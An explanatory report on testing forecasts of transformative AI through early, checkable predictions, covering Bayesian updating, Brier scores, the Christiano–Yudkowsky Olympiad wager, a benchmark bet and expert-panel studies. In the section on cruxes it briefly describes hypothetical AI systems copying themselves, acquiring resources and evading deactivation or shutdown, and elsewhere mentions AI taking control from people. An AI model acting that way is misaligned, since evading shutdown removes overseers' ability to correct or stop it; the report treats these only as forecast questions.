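# Using early predictions to test forecasts of powerful AI before it arrives

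## Why a dispute about a distant date needs earlier predictions

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world differ by decades. People who disagree about the date can wait for it to pass or look for intermediate predictions, which are dated, checkable claims about what should happen before the disputed event if a given view is right. Forecasters have tried this with public wagers, expert panels, measured trends, a published scenario and AI companies' forecasts.

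Suppose one person expects transformative AI in 2027, another expects it in 2045, and they wait until the end of 2027 to see who is right. If the AI has arrived by then, the second person has lost the time to prepare for it. If it has not, the first person was wrong, but the second could be wrong too, since it might still arrive in 2031 or 2038.

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that it expected "powerful AI", its term for AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works autonomously in millions of copies, by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research objected to waiting until mid-2027 to find out whether this was right. It argued that people should find out sooner if the prediction is wrong, and that if it is right, they need some sign of it while they can still change their plans. A reader of the AI Futures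 Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, similarly asked whether the group's model could no longer be tested until AI automated coding or 2031 ended, and wanted smaller milestones with named forecasters attached.

Early evidence does change forecasters' minds. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside estimate of how much faster research at the company had become. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions to the estimate, including a section on the many people who remained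 sceptical.

### What the forecasts are about

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. The definition is also hard to test, because it depends on consequences for the whole world, and people living through an industrial revolution may recognise it only in retrospect. Forecasters therefore often name a narrower event, and two people who give different years may be predicting different events.

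A timeline is a person's spread of probability over possible arrival dates. When someone gives a single year, it is usually their median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but it may just be a date they find plausible. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027, but its writers gave their own medians as 2030, 2033 and 2035 in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. New evidence can widen the spread as well as move it. The AI Futures Project expects a year of data to narrow its uncertainty on average, but notes that evidence for a later date may widen it, because the remaining probability then stretches over more years.

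Much of the disagreement concerns AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) includes in this any use of AI that speeds up the work, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems run from end to end. If the work speeds up enough, each generation of AI could shorten the wait for the next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most available data consists of scores on capability tests, which may not reflect how much automation happens in practice.

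This report uses two measurements throughout. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures difficulty rather than the model's own working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI help than without it, so 2x means twice as fast.

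### How much an observation should move a belief

Suppose a person gives the early view (2027) a probability of 10% and the later view (2045) 90%. One test is whether, by a certain date, an AI system will usually complete engineering tasks that take a person two weeks. Suppose this would have a probability of 60% if the early view is right and 5% if the later view is right. The Bayes factor is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the rival view, so here it is 60/5, or 12.

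Updating is easiest with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the AI passes the test, the person multiplies the odds by 12 and gets 12 to 9, a probability of 12/21, or about 57%. If it fails, the Bayes factor is 40/95, or about 0.42, so the odds become 0.42 to 9 and the probability of the early view falls to about 4.5%.

So a success moves this person by 47 percentage points and a failure by fewer than six. That may look like a test rigged in favour of the early view, but the success is also much less likely. Its overall probability is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5%, which leaves 89.5% for the failure. Weighted by these chances, the two possible results average back to the starting point:

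0.105 × 57.1% + 0.895 × 4.5% ≈ 10%

Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E, P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E). The right-hand side divides the cases in which H is true into those with E and those without it. So nobody can design a test that will raise their confidence on average. If a success would count in favour of a view, a failure must count against it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which the court broke this rule by treating both fear and calm as proof of a prisoner's guilt. Someone who hears only one half of such an argument cannot notice the fault, which is why scientists write down their predictions before the experiment.

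A prediction is a poor test if it is very likely under both views. For example, the prediction that next year's best model will beat this year's on some coding test might have a probability of 99% under the early view and 97% under the later one. The Bayes factor would then be 1.02, and a success would raise the probability of the early view from 10% to 10.2%. Ten such successes in a row, if independent, would raise it only to about 12%. A failure would cut it from 10% to 3.6%, but the chance of a failure is under 3%.

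Before either result is in, two tests can be compared by how much each would shift a person's belief on average. If the person's prior is p, and the observation has probability a under one view and b under the other, the average size of the shift is 2p(1 − p) × |a − b|. This is 9.9 percentage points for the two-week tasks and 0.36 percentage points for the coding test. With the prior held fixed, the shift depends only on the gap between a and b. A discriminating prediction is an intermediate prediction for which that gap is wide. Redwood Research similarly described the ideal as an event that Anthropic expects and the sceptics do not, and that would change the sceptics' minds considerably if it occurred.

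The result of this calculation depends on probabilities that are themselves judgements. If people who hold the later view would have given success on the two-week tasks a 30% chance, the Bayes factor is 2 and a success raises the probability of the early view only to 18%. Each side needs to state its own probability, because people tend to overestimate how much an event will surprise their opponents.

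### When rival forecasts part

Rival forecasts may not differ enough over the coming year for any prediction to tell them apart. Whether they do depends on their shapes, as three invented forecasts for the growth of time horizons show. In the first, time horizons double every six months. In the second, the first doubling also takes six months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. In the third, time horizons double every three months.

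| Growth in time horizon after | Steady, every 6 months | Starts at 6 months, then quickens | Steady, every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 4.3 times | 16 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 29 times | 256 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | about 415 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 years | 256 times | about 40,000 times | 65,536 times |

One year of data is enough to tell the third forecast from the first. It can't tell the second from the first, because no current measurement of time horizons is precise enough to separate 4 from 4.3, even though the second curve goes to infinity in the fifth year. People also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the real trend is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this disagreement a serious weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, because the choice can lead to vastly different dates.

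*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, are the clearest example of forecasts that diverge only late. The two camps wrote a joint article in Asterisk in 2025, after members of both had spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term disagreements that each side held strongly. They were surprised to find none. Both thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. A record test score was therefore almost no evidence for one view over the other, so they called for new metrics that could distinguish the two futures early. Their overlap depended on the dates they held at the time. The *AI 2027* camp has since moved its forecast much closer to 2027, so the two camps probably disagree about the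 next two years far more than they did.

Toner and colleagues found a further difficulty that more data may not resolve, which is that people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can interpret the same evidence differently. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp sees a limit on its general intelligence, while the fast camp sees poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the fast camp sees acceleration, while the slow camp answers that these tasks were easy to specify and check, and that progress will stop at the next obstacle. Both camps may be honest. If both would have given the observation about the same probability beforehand, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and neither has reason to change its view. The problem arises when a camp can't name any observation that would count against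 its view.

Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They expect that data about the top rungs may come only shortly before full automation, which adds to the problem. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long it takes to climb from each lower rung to the next.

Forecasts of very early dates are easier to test because progress that falls behind has little time to catch up. Redwood Research expected progress three to four times slower than Anthropic's date seemed to require, a difference that should be visible within months. This test assumes that progress is fairly smooth. Someone who expects powerful AI to come from a single sudden breakthrough can forecast the same date without expecting anything unusual before then.

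### Judging a record of forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

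Suppose eight out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each of them 80% scores 0.04 on the eight that happened and 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16. One who gave them all 95% averages 0.18, one who was certain of all ten averages 0.20, and one who said 50% every time averages 0.25. Lower scores are better under this rule, and forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they really believe.

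A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If half of twenty events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance to ten of the events, nine of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other ten, one of which happens. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.09.

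No single forecast can show whether its author is calibrated. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A miss is still some evidence against the view behind the forecast, though usually less than the view's critics suppose. If the early view gave an event a 50% chance and the later view gave it 5%, its failure to occur has a Bayes factor of 50/95, or about 0.53, for the early view. Someone who was 10% confident in the early view would drop to 5.5%, and someone evenly divided between the two would drop to 34%. Redwood Research reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's prediction, assuming the company meant a chance of about 50%, but insisted that the prediction's proponents should admit a miss if one occurs.

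Several misses are stronger evidence than one, and five independent misses of this kind would cut the odds that the early view is right about 25-fold. But milestones from a single scenario are seldom independent. If a shortage of computing power delays the first, it probably delays the rest, and multiplying the five reductions together would then count the same shortage five times.

### Fixing the rules in advance

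Early predictions can test a forecast only if both sides agree on whether the predicted events happened. They need resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging whether a prediction came true. Without them, each side can choose its interpretation after seeing the result. Even "early 2027" needs a rule. Redwood Research took it to mean the first third of the year but allowed that a charitable reader might accept the first half.

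Reasonable measures of uplift can give very different results. METR (2026) imagined a software engineer who divides the day between writing documents and writing code changes. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour, so the engineer starts to write more code. The engineer is now 1.67 times as fast on the old mix of tasks and 3 times as fast on the new mix, because the extra code would have taken much longer by hand. The value of the day's work rises by a factor of 2.24, under METR's assumption about how the engineer weighs the two products. A prediction that AI will make engineers twice as fast would be true on two of these measures and false on the other, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

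The criteria also need a measurement method that will still be reliable when the forecast is resolved. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so there would have been no reliable way to settle a bet on a 40-hour horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

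Someone must also be able to see the evidence and publish it. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it assessed research there, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even the people who saw that material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

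## Two public wagers on maths and benchmark results

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Christiano expected AI to speed up the world economy for some years before it became powerful enough to take control from people. Yudkowsky thought its economic effects might stay modest almost until that point. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, begins with Yudkowsky's 2008 debate against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky noted that people who expect gradual change usually also expect AI's large effects to come later.

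Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding an earlier event on which they differed. Yudkowsky proposed several that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect such salaries either, and thought nobody would spend that much on a model until humanity had already dealt with the main danger. They came closer to a bet on economic growth. In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post that set out their eventual wager, Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end of the world looked too near for four such years to happen first.

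Yudkowsky also tried to score new results as they came in. In another exchange with Christiano, he called one result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he thought EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the reports about it were true. Verdicts like these are hard to check because they depend on what each side would have predicted beforehand.

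### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. Researchers had already posed an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that wins a gold medal, and the forecasting site Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at "at least 16%". Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, at first thought it was significantly more than five years away. Within a week he had looked up past problems and medal thresholds and moved to 8%.

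Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022 that the wager was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, within the contestants' time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally problem 6, and invited Yudkowsky to bet on that too. The only stake was credit as a forecaster, and Yudkowsky would get none for a silver or bronze medal, which Christiano put at about 20%. In 2024 a specialised Google system scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver but not gold, so the wager stayed open.

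Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed resolution criteria on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market where people bet play money. Only complete solutions would count. A system could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. The deadline also needed a rule, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which might allow a company to attempt the July problems in December. Christiano would have given that looser version a 10% chance.

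In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded the proofs. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, as Mowshowitz reported in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

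The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method a company had not disclosed in advance. He pointed out that students would also do far better if their team leader gave them several days per problem or handed in only the best of six attempts. Christiano's criteria ruled out extra time and limited selection among attempts, but they gave the benefit of the doubt to any company that made its attempt within a week of the contest. Christiano accepted the result, and the market resolved to yes in December 2025.

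Neither system had solved the hardest problem, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. Mowshowitz thought this made the outcome less clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve that problem. For the following year, a forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* listed AI solving the hardest Olympiad problem as a low-end prediction.

### What the medal was worth as evidence

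Yudkowsky gave AI a 0.16 probability of succeeding and Christiano gave it 0.08, so the Bayes factor for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's is 0.16/0.08, or 2. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should move to 67% for Yudkowsky's. If AI had failed, the factor would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and the same person would have moved to 48%.

The factor is small because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky would have had to say 80% to get a factor of 10, and even 100% would have given him only 12.5. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit than a factor of 2 if AI won. He therefore invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance, which would also have counted more against him if AI lost, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

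Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. The odds would rise by factors of 2 and about 2.3. He expected to update somewhat less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

It is less clear that the two numbers represented the two views. Christiano at first suggested that after a gold medal, observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that his rule was unreasonable as a prescription. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, when people really wanted to know whose model of AI was right. A belief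 in gradual progress does not require a figure as low as 8%. One early trader on the Manifold market found the price at 58%, far above both men's estimates.

Christiano had also warned that the result would be weak evidence on whether progress is continuous, because researchers had invested little in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Google's systems then scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Two scores from differently built systems are too little to establish a trend, though a believer in gradual progress could point out that they differ by only one problem.

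The medal also depended on which problems came up. In 2022 a commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, warned that some years' problems suit machines, and that on the 2015 paper a specialised program might score 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6. Similarly, in 2025 AI systems solved five problems but not the sixth. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, argued that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any a system had solved.

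Mowshowitz found the result more significant because of how the companies achieved it. Christiano had thought that if AI won gold, it would probably be with a traditional theorem prover, in a year when the threshold for gold was low. OpenAI and Google used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. The method was what surprised many observers most, but it didn't affect the score because the wager counted gold by either method equally.

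### Seven milestones against short timelines

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They bet that at most one of seven events would happen by a set date. Barnett later found fault with nearly every item on the list.

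| Event | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily get there in 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps |
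| Over 80% on the competition-level problems of APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test cases |
| Gold at the Olympiad, on Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

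Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 that two or more of the events would happen by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 that this would happen by the start of 2030. To expect to at least break even, Helm-Burger needed to be at least 75% confident of winning, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance.

Barnett began to doubt the bet within months. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems, found many of them simple, and learned that the earlier record came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November he expected to lose, and on 16 March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, he conceded. Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

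Both conceded before the terms required it. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded anyway because he expected to lose and thought that a win on a technicality would be uninteresting. Later results supported his expectation. A maths-specialised version of Google's Gemini passed 90% on MATH in May 2024, although researchers disagreed about whether test problems had leaked into models' training data. The Olympiad gold followed in July 2025, before the 2026 date.

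The format made the bet harder to win than it looked. Two events out of seven were enough to lose it, so the easiest two would decide it. If each event had an independent 25% chance, the probability of at least two would be

1 − 0.75^7 − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6 ≈ 56%

Someone who thought each item on the list was unlikely should therefore have declined an even bet. AI progress tends to raise scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes the true figure less certain, but the weakest items on the list still needed checking.

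This wager also can't be used to compute a useful Bayes factor. An even bet shows only that one side put the chance above 50% and the other below it, and estimates of 51% and 49% would have been enough. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet and took it only because the odds were generous. Critics also pointed out that a person could give the original claim a probability of about 30% and still refuse a bet that required 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.

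### Whether benchmarks were the right thing to bet on

One objection is that neither wager tested the capability in dispute. Barnett saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. When a reader told him that his loss should lead him to expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, he disagreed, because his own view was also consistent with AI passing the tests long before it changed the world. Still, over about two years he moved his median forecast for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from around 2070 to 2047.

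Mathematicians raised the same objection to the Olympiad result. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an Olympiad gold medal, he could not help the researchers there. In July 2025 he considered it an open question whether machines could get from school-level techniques to modern research. Daniel Litt noted that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

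Barnett's main defence of using benchmarks was that they were neutral between the rival views. People who expect an abrupt takeoff would refuse a bet on economic growth, because they think AI may have almost no economic effect until very late. They would also refuse a bet on robots. The person whose post had provoked the offer explained that an AI could become dangerous through extremely capable software engineering while self-driving cars still failed. Both camps expected high test scores before the disputed event, so they could bet on those.

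The drawback of this neutrality is that if both camps expect AI to pass a test eventually, the test can distinguish them only if they expect clearly different dates. Barnett and Besiroglu chose their dates without studying how hard the tests were. Barnett first concluded from Minerva that MATH had turned out to be surprisingly easy, and at that point he moved his overall forecast by only a few years. Christiano had made a similar correction more easily, by looking at the Olympiad problems before he settled on his number.

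### Why not bet on the final event

Someone who expects powerful AI to kill everyone, or to make money irrelevant, gains nothing from a bet on its arrival that pays out afterwards. To avoid this problem, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start of their bet. Yudkowsky must pay him back with winnings if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

A bet of this kind is effectively a loan, and it has to compete with other loans. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance that the world ends within five years. A sceptic pays the pessimist €10,000 now and gets €20,000 back if the world survives. The pessimist expects to repay €10,000 on average, which looks fair. But a bank that charged 10% a year would ask for only about €16,100 after five years, and the pessimist would also repay the bank only if the world survived. So the pessimist should prefer the bank. The sceptic wants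 more than ordinary interest, because the pessimist may spend the money and default.

Not everyone can borrow on such terms. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a wager that runs to the end of 2027, one participant could get only loans secured on cryptocurrency, at a rate of about 10% that was not guaranteed to last. Another thought it better to give money to a campaign immediately than to lock up twice as much to receive the same sum. Even when both sides like a bet, nobody learns anything from it before its final date.

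Betting on early events avoids most of this. Helm-Burger bet on "frightening progress" by 2030 and expected money to still be useful when the bet ended. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded and paid, and one of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

The waiting time still matters, because Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a stake of $1,500 over nearly eight years. That is a return of less than 4% a year, and one critic noted that an index fund should do better. Someone who believed in short timelines could sensibly decline at those odds, although one reader, seeing that few people took the offer, wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them.

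## Expert panels and the search for early questions that divide them

The Olympiad wager compared two people's forecasts, based on a few hours' thought, and the bet on seven milestones did not reveal the probabilities behind it. Panels can do better because their organisers ask many people for explicit probabilities on the same questions and can score the answers without finding anyone willing to bet. One early proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called for tournaments that would hold participants accountable for short-term accuracy and test ways to advance stalled debates about the long term.

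The Forecasting Research Institute has since run several such panels on AI. It usually compares experts in a subject with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament held by a US intelligence research agency.

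### The 2022 tournament and its first results

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to persuade one another but mostly failed. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

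By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. It reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI had done much better than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to each of four results that later occurred, and the Bayes factor for the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'.

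| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But the same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the true factor may not be much larger than the factor for one result alone. This factor also applies only to forecasts of test scores. The groups differed far more about extinction, by about eightfold.

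When the institute scored all the subjects together, the experts' advantage disappeared, and they were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions in their own fields. One reason may be that experts also expected faster change in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better results on the AI questions may therefore reflect higher expectations for the technology they study, rather than better forecasting.

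Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it was still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

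### Pairing concerned and sceptical forecasters

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this by bringing together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The organisers chose eleven others, including AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

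Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The answers had to be known by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Of these, 33 became questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four received about an hour's work from each person.

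Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying more attention. So some of this small convergence came from the news rather than the discussions. Academic collaborations between opponents seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and most of the others said it was complicated.

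Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments. Both sides also expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. A test of whether capable AI arrives this century would therefore not settle most of their dispute.

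### How much a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues valued each crux by how far its answer should move a person on average. Their example is Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens she will raise her 20% to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it does not happen, because

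0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Alice therefore has a 35% chance of moving by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of moving by 4.3, an average of 5.6. The study used a logarithmic version of this average, since a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If a person's probability goes from p to q, the size of the move is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

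With base-10 logarithms, Alice's two possible moves have sizes of 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their weighted average is 0.0045. If an oracle could tell her today whether the catastrophe will happen, her average move would be 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% as much to her as the oracle.

Real cruxes scored about as low. The best one for the concerned group was worth 2.4% as much as the oracle to its median member, and the best one for the sceptics 1.2%. Both questions were about whether people like the group's own members would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and the sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. These are poor tests of a theory about AI because the answers depend on what other forecasters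 come to believe.

A crux can also change two people's forecasts a lot without bringing them closer together. The study therefore calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. For the median pair, called Blake and Yael in the study, the probabilities of catastrophe were as follows.

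| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The study combined these into 22.2% using the geometric mean of their odds. This makes the expected gap 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The study also measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the crux removes 5.35% of it, and converts that reduction into an expected gap of 21.48 points.

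Even this small gain depends on whose probability of the finding is used. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Nobody can expect evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction, so Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average. Blake can expect Yael to become less worried because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does.

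Most of the expected convergence would come from the concerned group lowering its forecasts if evaluators found nothing. If evaluators did find the abilities they were testing for, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would barely change the gap between the groups. A few concerned participants said the finding would reassure them, because it would show that evaluations work. One sceptic objected that a model might only just meet the criteria.

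Some popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast at all if US economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it. Arithmetic partly explains this, since someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Participants judged one crux at a time, so the study does not show how much several surprises together would have changed their forecasts.

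### Looking for better questions

The institute also tried to improve the questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would change it considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening. They could then suppose one event had occurred and name a later one, building a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how the result of each question would change their own forecasts.

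McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

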